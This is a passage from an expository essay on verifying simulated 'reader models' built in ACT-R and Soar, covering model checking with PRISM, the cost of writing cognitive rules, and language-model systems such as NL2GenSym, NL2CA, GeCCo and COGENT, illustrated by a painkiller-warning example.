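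The nearest precedent for verifying a reader model is work on a driver model. In *Correct-by-Construction Advanced Driver Assistance Systems based on a Cognitive Architecture*, Eiras, Lahijanian and Kwiatkowska (2019) started from an ACT-R model of a person driving on a multi-lane motorway. The driver and car together form a continuous, high-dimensional system that no checker could search state by state, so the researchers abstracted it to a finite Markov model. They used that model to verify properties of the driver's behaviour and to design driver assistance that meets a formal specification.

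In this work, unlike the copilot study, the architecture represents the human, and the machine's behaviour depends on what the human is likely to do. A developer could use a reader model similarly, with the checker helping to choose between drafts of an answer. Driving is an easier problem, though, because engineers can compare the model with drivers second by second and can describe a motorway with a few quantities such as speed and position, whereas no short list of quantities describes an answer about medicines.

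When a model is too large to search, a checker can sample runs at random and estimate the probability with a margin of error, which is called statistical model checking. *Negative Transfer in Task-based Human Reliability Analysis*, by Bolton, Riabova and colleagues, builds on earlier studies that combined this method with models of human tasks to predict error rates. It uses PRISM to add a source of error in which people carry old habits over to a system that has changed. A woman who had safely taken the cold remedy before the manufacturer added the painkiller could make that kind of mistake.

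Sampling may be all a developer needs for many texts. If the true chance of forgetting is 11%, a thousand simulated readers will usually give an estimate between 9% and 13%. Exhaustive checking is worth the extra effort when the model contains choices that nobody can assign a probability to, since a random sample can't represent them.

### A specification for the warning

For the painkiller, a specification could say that the warning is unavailable when the woman decides, with probability at most 0.15. Call the warning unavailable if it isn't in the retrieval buffer when the rule that chooses a dose fires. In PRISM's notation, this becomes

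P<=0.15 [ F (deciding & unavailable) ]

where F means "at some point in the run" and & means "and". The limit of 0.15 is invented, and it applies to memory alone, not to overdoses.

The model needs only a few states if it uses the retrieval figures from the 100-second example. The reader wants the remedy and searches her memory, and the search either succeeds or fails before she chooses a dose. Adding the sentence about food raises the failure rate of the search from 11% to 28%, which changes the result for the answer from pass to reject.

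A model checker becomes useful when the reader's rules are more complex than in this example, which only requires comparing 0.11 with 0.15. The table includes two other readers. One searches again if her first attempt fails, with new noise each time. The other follows the rules described in the case for ACT-R and skips the search 88% of the time.

| Reader's rules | Unavailable without the food sentence | Unavailable with the food sentence |
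|---|---|---|
| Searches once | 11%, passes | 28%, fails |
| Searches again after a failure | 1%, passes | 8%, passes |
| Usually skips the search | 89%, fails | 91%, fails |

The verdict depends more on one rule about searching than on the sentence about food. The sentence is tolerable if the reader tries the search twice, and removing it makes almost no difference if the reader rarely searches.

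If an auditor doesn't know which of the three readers the woman resembles, the modeller can leave the choice open and use PRISM to compute the highest probability across all three. That probability is 91% with the sentence and 89% without it, so both drafts fail. This is the bounding approach again, but PRISM can also report which choices produce the worst case.

### Why activation and learning enlarge the search

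The example stays small because it replaces the warning's activation with a single probability, calculated in advance. In a full ACT-R model, activation is continuous, depends on the time of every past use, and changes even when the reader does nothing. A checker that works through separate states must first divide activation into ranges.

If those ranges are too wide, the checker can reject a draft that meets the limit. A limit of 15% corresponds to an activation of 0.52, and the warning has an activation of 0.62 in the answer without the food sentence. With ranges 0.25 wide, the warning falls between 0.5 and 0.75. To be safe, the checker must assume the lowest value, which gives a failure rate of 16%, so it rejects the draft. With ranges 0.1 wide, it can assume an activation of 0.6, which gives 12%, and the draft passes.

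Narrower activation ranges produce more states. With perfect memory, each of ten chunks is either stored or not, which makes 1,024 combinations. If activation from −5 to 5 is divided into ranges of 0.25, each chunk has 40 possible values and the ten together have about 10¹⁶ combinations. Ranges of 0.1 raise that to 10²⁰. Most of these could never occur, and a good checker avoids visiting them, but a modeller who wants precise probabilities for several facts at once will soon run out of computer memory.

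Approximation is another way out, with its own cost. To check timing in the model of spatial reasoning, Langenfeld and colleagues replaced ACT-R's equation for base-level activation with a linear one:

A = ln 2 − ln(1 − δ) − δ(t − t_c)

Here δ is the decay rate and t − t_c is the time since the chunk first appeared. They used it to show that their method can handle activation at all, and the solver again needed only a fraction of a second. But in this version activation falls linearly with time, whereas in ACT-R it falls with the logarithm of time. With a decay rate of 0.5 and time measured in seconds, the approximation lowers activation by 0.5 between one second and two, where ACT-R's equation for a single use lowers it by 0.35. Between 10 seconds and 100, the approximation lowers it by 45 and ACT-R by 1.15. If the approximation were used in the painkiller example, every simulated reader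 would forget the warning within minutes, and any proof based on it would apply to a different model of memory from ACT-R's.

Learning also makes verification harder because it changes the rules being checked. If production compilation could create any of 20 merged rules during a task, the model might end up with any of about a million sets of rules. Each rule also has a utility that changes with experience, which adds another continuous quantity to be divided into discrete ranges. In Soar, chunking can add a rule after a single impasse, and a proof about the agent as originally written may then no longer apply.

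A modeller could reasonably switch off rule learning in the painkiller model, since reading one answer is unlikely to give the woman a new habit. That would be harder to defend for someone who consults an assistant every day and gradually learns that its warnings seldom matter. In both cases the modeller has to leave the storage of new facts on, because a reader who stores nothing has no warning to recall.

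### Proof and fit to people

A model checker tests whether a model meets a specification, and data about people enter only through the numbers and rules the modeller supplied. The two ways of counting time gave the woman a 54% or a 0.2% chance of forgetting the warning by evening, so PRISM could prove that the answer violates the 15% limit in the first model and meets it in the second. Both proofs would be correct for the chunks the encoder supplied, but only a study that tested readers ten hours later could show which model predicts forgetting more accurately.

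Verification can make the comparison between a model and people fairer, which was the Freiburg group's original purpose. They point out that a programming error can make a sound theory disagree with the data, or an unsound one agree. The mistake they found affected only one in sixteen combinations of premises, so the model's average error rate looked normal. If such errors are removed and people forget the warning more often than the model predicts, the modeller has better reason to blame the theory or its parameters than a typing error.

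## What a model costs to build, and whether language models can write it

A model checker can find a mistyped rule, but somebody has to write the rules first. Suppose a modeller spends a week on the reader with the painkiller, working out what she knows about cold remedies and when she would check a packet. The next user asks the assistant whether a mushroom is safe to eat, and another asks how to get out of a lease. Soar's fixed building blocks, as Laird describes them, contain no knowledge of mushrooms or leases, and neither do ACT-R's, so the modeller would have to add it. At a week for each kind of question, a thousand kinds would take one modeller about 20 years.

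A critic could accept every result in favour of ACT-R's memory equations and still reject the architectures because of the work needed to build each model. The equations are general, but a developer can't use them on a new topic until someone has supplied the facts, rules and settings for it. Centaur, whatever its faults, accepts questions about topics as different as mushrooms and medicines without this preparation.

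Large systems give some idea of the effort. By the late 1990s, TacAir-Soar, which flew simulated military aircraft in training exercises, had more than 5,000 rules. An ACT-R "synthetic teammate", which replaced one member of a simulated drone crew and exchanged typed messages with the others, took years to build. Developers of intelligent tutoring programs, some of which grew out of ACT-R, have often estimated 200 to 300 hours of work for each hour of teaching. At that rate, an answer that takes a minute to read would need more than three hours of modelling, though the comparison is rough because tutor developers also write lessons and design screens.

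How much work a new model takes depends on how much of an earlier one the modeller can reuse. In *Patterns and Conflicts for the Specification and Verification of Cognitive Models* (2004), Mili, MacKlem and colleagues wrote that a model of a single task could easily exceed thousands of rules, and that modellers typically started each one from scratch. A model written for one architecture couldn't run on another, and people who did reuse a model adapted it by hand, without an established method. Tools have improved since 2004, but in *NL2GenSym* (2025), Yuan, Zeng and colleagues still describe writing Soar rules as slow work that demands extensive experience. They have a reason to stress this, since they propose a way to automate it.

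A reader model might allow more reuse than these reports suggest, because the rules for parsing a sentence or searching memory needn't be specific to painkillers. As a made-up example, if 500 general rules served every topic and each topic needed 20 more, a thousand topics would take 20,500 rules, instead of 520,000 if each topic's model were written separately. The saving disappears if readers treat a medical warning very differently from a clause in a lease.

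### Fitting a model and testing it

Each new model also gives the modeller more choices to adjust until the output looks right. In *How Persuasive Is a Good Fit?* (2000), Seth Roberts and Harold Pashler argued that a close match between a model and data is weak evidence if the model could have matched other plausible data equally well. A modeller should therefore show which results the model rules out, and that the data are precise enough to distinguish those results from the ones it allows.

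The painkiller model would fail this test if a modeller fitted it to a single number. If 30% of real readers had forgotten the warning by evening, ACT-R would match that exactly with a retrieval threshold of −3.31, given the earlier settings and no rival statement in the answer. If 70% had forgotten, −2.80 would match. The fit is no evidence for the model, because the modeller can find a threshold to match any percentage.

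The same equations make a real prediction when they are applied to a second text. If the threshold stays at −3.31 and the assistant adds the sentence about food, the model predicts that 58% of readers will forget the warning. A trial could easily show that this is wrong.

Defenders of ACT-R can point to models that were exposed to this kind of risk. Lewis and Vasishth fitted only one number across their five reading experiments. None of the settings that Engelmann and colleagues tried reversed the direction of the model's predicted interference effects, which is why the contrary data were so informative. Shared parameters also reduce the work of building a model, because a developer who can reuse a decay rate doesn't have to run a new experiment for every text.

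This defence works less well for the models that come closest to modelling belief and action. In the painkiller example, the chance of forgetting by evening is 18% at the lowest retrieval threshold that Budiu and Anderson used (−3.5), and forgetting is almost certain at the highest (−0.35). The phishing model also needed changes to its default settings before it matched people's judgements.

Modellers have even more freedom in choosing rules. In the PRISM example, whether the reader searched her memory mattered far more than the sentence about food, but a count of free parameters would not include that choice. To avoid adjusting the rules to fit the results, a modeller could settle them on one group of texts, publish predictions for a second group, and only then collect data from readers.

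### Earlier ways to save work

Mili and colleagues proposed to make at least the specification of a model reusable. They separate what counts as doing a task from what makes the performance human, such as its timing and errors. They define the task with patterns, which must eventually happen, and conflicts, which must never happen. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, one pattern requires the player to put every removed disk back on a peg, and one conflict forbids her to pick up a second disk before she has done so. A modeller can use the same patterns and conflicts for an ACT-R model and a Soar model. For the painkiller, a useful conflict would forbid the simulated reader to act on a fact she had neither read nor already known. But someone would still have to write the rules that satisfy the specification.

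High-level languages such as Herbal make the rules easier to write. The modeller describes goals and operators in a more readable form, and a compiler produces the Soar code. The modeller spends less time on syntax but still has to know what people do.

CogTool, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, removes the need to write rules for one kind of prediction. A designer demonstrates a task on mock-ups of an interface, and the tool generates a model that predicts how long a skilled user would take. This works because the user is assumed to know the steps already and make no mistakes, but neither can be assumed of a reader.

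Another approach is to reuse small pieces of skill. Niels Taatgen's theory of primitive information-processing elements, or PRIMs, breaks production rules into small steps, such as comparing two items or copying an item between buffers. Practice on one task builds combinations of these steps that can speed up another task. A 2021 dissertation by Bryan Stearns, listed on Soar's *Publications* page, models the theory in Soar. PRIMs reduce what a simulated person has to learn for a new task, but the modeller still has to describe the task.

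Researchers have also tried teaching agents instead of programming them. In interactive task learning, a person explains a task in words and the agent builds its own representation of it. James Kirk and Laird used this method to teach Soar agents simple games. A developer might similarly tell a simulated reader, "You don't know what is in cold remedies." But the agents understand very little language. *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* says that the agents would not work well with people who hadn't learned their limited vocabulary and grammar. Anderson and colleagues had the same problem with their ACT-R model and had to reword its radar instructions.

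Dotlačil used a treebank to avoid writing most of his parser's rules by hand, but no comparable collection records, in a form ACT-R can use, what people know about medicines and how they choose between them. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about both, so researchers have begun using them to write the rules.

### Soar rules from a description

In an early trial, Wu, Souza and colleagues used ChatGPT-4 and Google Bard as conversational assistants to work on a driving model in ACT-R and an education model in Soar (*Comparing LLMs for Prompt-Enhanced ACT-R and Soar Model Development*, 2024). A person guided the exchange, and the team documented the chatbots' mistakes. Both chatbots are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest. Soar's publication list includes a 2025 successor, *Evaluating LLM Translation for Prompt-Enhanced ACT-R and Soar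 Models*. Its authors include Wu and Bhattacharyya, whose team translated the Soar copilot for a model checker.

Yuan and colleagues built NL2GenSym, a system that writes Soar rules without a person's help. It starts with a water-jug puzzle in plain English, such as how to measure one litre with a three-litre jug and a five-litre jug. One language model, the generator, looks up relevant parts of Soar's documentation and example programs, then writes a set of rules. Soar runs them, and a second language model, the critic, reads the record of the run and suggests changes. The generator then tries again. The system saves the best rules so far as an example for later attempts.

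Without an example, the language models failed on all 100 puzzles. With one hand-written example but no critic or documentation, they solved 55 or 66, depending on the model. The table compares the full system with the hand-written rules in numbers of puzzles, converted from the reported percentages.

| Puzzles | Number | Hand-written rules | NL2GenSym with Gemini | NL2GenSym with Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
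| Easy | 25 | 25 | 24 | 24 |
| Medium | 25 | 25 | 23 | 23 |
| Hard (more than 10 steps) | 30 | 14 | 23 | 26 |
| Three jugs | 20 | 20 | 16 | 18 |
| All | 100 | 84 | 86 | 91 |

The generated rules did better in total, but only because of the hard puzzles. On the other 70, the hand-written rules never failed, while the generated rules failed seven times with Gemini and five times with Qwen. The hand-written rules did badly on hard puzzles because they explore possible moves with little direction, and Yuan and colleagues stopped any run after 500,000 cycles. The researchers deliberately kept the hand-written rules basic, so the comparison doesn't show that NL2GenSym writes better rules than an expert trying to write efficient ones.

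NL2GenSym also started with the hand-written rules as its first example, so it adapted and improved a working solution instead of inventing one from a description. A developer with no working model of a mushroom forager would have a harder task. The 2025 language models failed completely without an example, but newer ones may not, since they are much better programmers.

The critic was the most valuable part of the system. Without it, the success rate fell by 23 percentage points, and the rules again took more than a thousand times as many cycles as necessary. However, Yuan and colleagues didn't compare the rules with human data, and the critic rewards correct solutions that take few cycles, which is the wrong goal for a reader model. With Qwen, the average successful run took 15.8 cycles. At 50 milliseconds per cycle, the usual figure for models of people, that is 0.8 seconds, not counting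 the time needed to pour the water. Few people could even read the puzzle that fast. A critic with the same aim would reward rules that made the painkiller reader remember every warning, whether or not real readers do.

### ACT-R rules from interviews

For *NL2CA*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 34 people to drive in virtual reality through three awkward situations, with about 70 trials in each, and then interviewed them about what they had done and why. Language models turned the interviews into rules for pyactr, a Python version of ACT-R.

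The translation goes through linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. "If the car in front is slow, I change lane" becomes

G(slow car ahead → change lane)

where G means "at every moment". This has the same form as a production rule, so the last step is simple. The system discards formulas that contain "eventually" or "until", because Deng and colleagues consider them too complex for a single production rule. For medicines, that would be a serious loss. "I wait until four hours have passed" is exactly the kind of habit that keeps people from taking too much.

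The system checks the first translation in three ways. Language models acting as critics compare each formula with the original sentence and flag needed revisions. The system then runs each rule in pyactr and returns any error message to the language model that wrote the rule. It also compares rule names to remove duplicates. Running the rules exposes only those that don't work, so the critics have to catch any that work but have the wrong meaning.

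On a small, difficult set of test sentences unrelated to the interviews, 80.6% of the final formulas were correct, up from 22.2% for the small language model that writes the first drafts. On a larger set, accuracy fell from 97.5% for the small model alone to 90.2% for the final formulas. The small model had trained on sentences from the larger set, and the critics apparently introduced errors into some translations that were already correct. An older method that relies on a person's corrections scored 94.4% on the difficult set and 78.3% on the larger one.

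If each rule in a 40-rule model had a 90.2% chance of being right, independently of the others, all 40 would be right less than 2% of the time. An expert would still have to read every rule, though that should take less time than writing them.

Deng and colleagues did compare their models with people. They adjusted the utility of each rule by rewarding the model whenever its action matched what a driver had done in the same situation. The table shows results for three models: one built by human experts, one that follows the interviews literally, and one in which a language model also filled in details the drivers hadn't mentioned.

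| Measure | People | Experts' model | Interviews only | Interviews plus added details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success on the highway | 54% | 25% | 59% | 12% |
| Success at the junction | 84% | 75% | 86% | 77% |
| Success in the lane change | 86% | 96% | 91% | 64% |
| Time at the junction | 16.1 s | 10.2 s | 7.3 s | 8.8 s |
| Drift within the lane on the highway | 27.9 cm | 25.8 cm | 9.4 cm | 10.7 cm |

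The model that followed the interviews came within six percentage points of people's success rate in every situation, while the experts' model never came that close. It also came closest, on average, to the mix of decisions drivers made in the ten most common circumstances. These results are better evidence of human-like behavior than anything in the water-jug study.

The last two rows are less encouraging. At the junction, the interview model succeeded about as often as people but took less than half as long. On the highway, it kept to its lane much more precisely than people did. A model of a driver should drift as much as drivers do, but Deng and colleagues count small deviations as good driving. They also trained the models on these drivers' data and describe no separate group held out for the comparison.

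The added details made the model worse. Deng and colleagues suspect they put too many conditions on the rules, leaving the simulated driver with fewer options than people had. Their result is a warning for developers who would skip the interviews and ask a language model how a typical patient behaves.

Interviews also miss part of the painkiller case. Unlike a driver explaining why he braked, the woman can't describe a warning that never came to mind. She could still describe her habits with medicines, and ACT-R's memory equations could model the forgetting.

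The way the system learns utilities would also make it underestimate rare behaviour. A rule earns 10 points when it matches the human choice and 0 when it doesn't, less a small deduction for delay, so its utility settles near ten times the share of people who make that choice. The model picks between competing rules using ACT-R's usual formula, with a noise setting t of √2. Suppose 95% of people leave the cold remedy in the cupboard and 5% take it. The utilities settle near 9.5 and 0.5, and the model takes the remedy only 0.17% of the time, understating the danger by a factor of about 29. Deng and colleagues don't report such a case, but it follows from their settings. A developer could correct it by fitting the utilities to the proportions instead of rewarding the more common choice.

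### Models revised against human data

A system can also use human data to decide which model to keep. *Generating Computational Cognitive Models* (2025) describes a pipeline called GeCCo that does this. GeCCo gives a language model an experiment's instructions, participants' data and a function template, and the language model proposes several candidate models. GeCCo fits these to held-out data, and the language model revises its proposals based on how well each one predicted the data. The researchers tested GeCCo with three open-source language models on four human data sets, covering decision making, learning, planning and memory.

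The critic in this loop rewards agreement with people, which is the right aim for a reader model. But GeCCo doesn't write ACT-R or Soar rules, so each model can have its own account of memory. That gives up the shared parameters that are the main reply to Roberts and Pashler. The same kind of loop could instead propose rules for a fixed version of ACT-R, with the decay rate and time per rule locked.

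Automation also makes the problem of fitting worse. A person might try five versions of a model before publishing, whereas a language model can try hundreds. Once the developer has used the held-out data to guide those revisions, the data no longer provide an independent test, and the developer needs another group of readers whose answers weren't used in the search. In the painkiller example, somebody still has to recruit those readers, show them the answer in the morning and ask them about it in the evening.

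### Language models inside the reader

A language model can write the rules before anyone runs the reader model, so an auditor can read them and a model checker can search them. But the assistant's next answer doesn't exist at that stage and has to be converted into chunks when it arrives, so researchers have also put language models inside the running architecture.

*Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* describes a robot system in which a Soar agent uses a language model to turn a person's words into simpler or more formal statements. The agent can also get common-sense knowledge from the model, such as how to cook a potato. It checks each reply against its information about the room and can ask the person to confirm the reply before acting. The agent's rules and memories stay readable, as does each statement the language model returns. The design is still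 mostly a plan. The researchers tested separate pieces with ChatGPT but had done little to connect a language model to the agent.

Neither safeguard would help a reader model much. The painkiller answer contains no false statement for Soar to detect, and there is no real reader yet to confirm what the answer means.

A language model's accuracy can itself be a problem, because a reader model should misunderstand an answer as often as people do, unlike a robot that has to understand its owner correctly. If the language model always works out which product "it" refers to, the simulated woman will always store the right warning, and the safety check will miss the risk of misreading that Lewis and Vasishth's parser could predict.

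Laird, Wray and colleagues explore a deeper combination, in which a Transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, becomes one of Soar's memories and learns from the agent's experience as it happens. Soar's rules would still show when the reader tried to retrieve a memory and how she used it. But if she failed to recall a warning, the cause would be inside the network, and psychologists would have no activation equation to dispute.

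COGENT, the simulated desktop user by Chi and colleagues, uses GPT-5.4 for most of the mental steps. Its written records include states such as frustration and effort, which the ACT-R models of memory and phishing don't represent. In one demonstration, the researchers raised the simulated user's initial frustration, and it asked for help after failing once to open a report. A calmer version tried again and succeeded.

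Chi and colleagues compared the simulated states with reports from 42 participants, because one demonstration doesn't show that frustration affects people the same way. COGENT's states rose and fell together in much the same pattern as the participants' (a rank correlation of 0.86). It did worse at connecting states to actions. Participants who felt more time pressure switched less between mouse and keyboard, but in COGENT the relationship was in the opposite direction and not significant.

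The records may also explain less of the behaviour than they seem to. Chi and colleagues changed several modules and measured how often COGENT still predicted the recorded human action. Withholding COGENT's assessment of its previous action reduced accuracy. Letting it see the whole screen, or limiting its memory to the current step, made no detectable difference. The test could have missed small effects, but an auditor shouldn't assume that a module affects the predictions just because it appears in the diagram.

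Some of COGENT's advantage may come from using more computation. On 43 tasks, its action sequences were closer to people's than those of an ordinary agent told to imitate a user. When that agent chose each step by voting among five proposals, which roughly matched COGENT's number of calls, the difference was no longer significant. COGENT still came closer to people's overall mix of actions, but its sequences differed from people's about twice as much as people's differed from one another.

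The most serious problem for a reader model is knowledge that the records don't contain. Chi and colleagues acknowledge that what GPT-5.4 learned in training affects COGENT's interpretations even when its memory store is empty. An auditor could delete every fact about cold remedies from the simulated woman's memory and still see her avoid the overdose, because GPT-5.4 still has that information from training. The answer would then pass for a reason that doesn't apply to the real woman. The conflict in the style of Mili and colleagues, which forbids acting on facts she never had, would be very hard to enforce because the forbidden fact never appears as a record.

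The position of the language model therefore determines how much an auditor can examine:

| What the language model does | What an auditor can read | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Writes rules in advance | Every rule and setting before use | Why it proposed those rules and not others |
| Converts each answer into chunks | The chunks, and all the rules that use them | Why it chose one reading of the text |
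| Serves as a memory | Requests to memory and what comes back | What it has stored, and why a retrieval fails |
| Performs recall, appraisal and choice | Records passed between the steps | How each step turns one record into the next |

In an ACT-R reader with generated rules and a language model as its encoder, memory and choice could still be inspected. A developer could make the encoder safer by having it list every plausible reading of a sentence, so that a model checker could test the reader under each. In "it also contains this drug", for example, "it" might mean the cold remedy or a cough syrup mentioned earlier. The auditor could read the list and add to it, but she would have to do so for each new answer, and the test would not cover a misreading that neither she nor the language model had listed.
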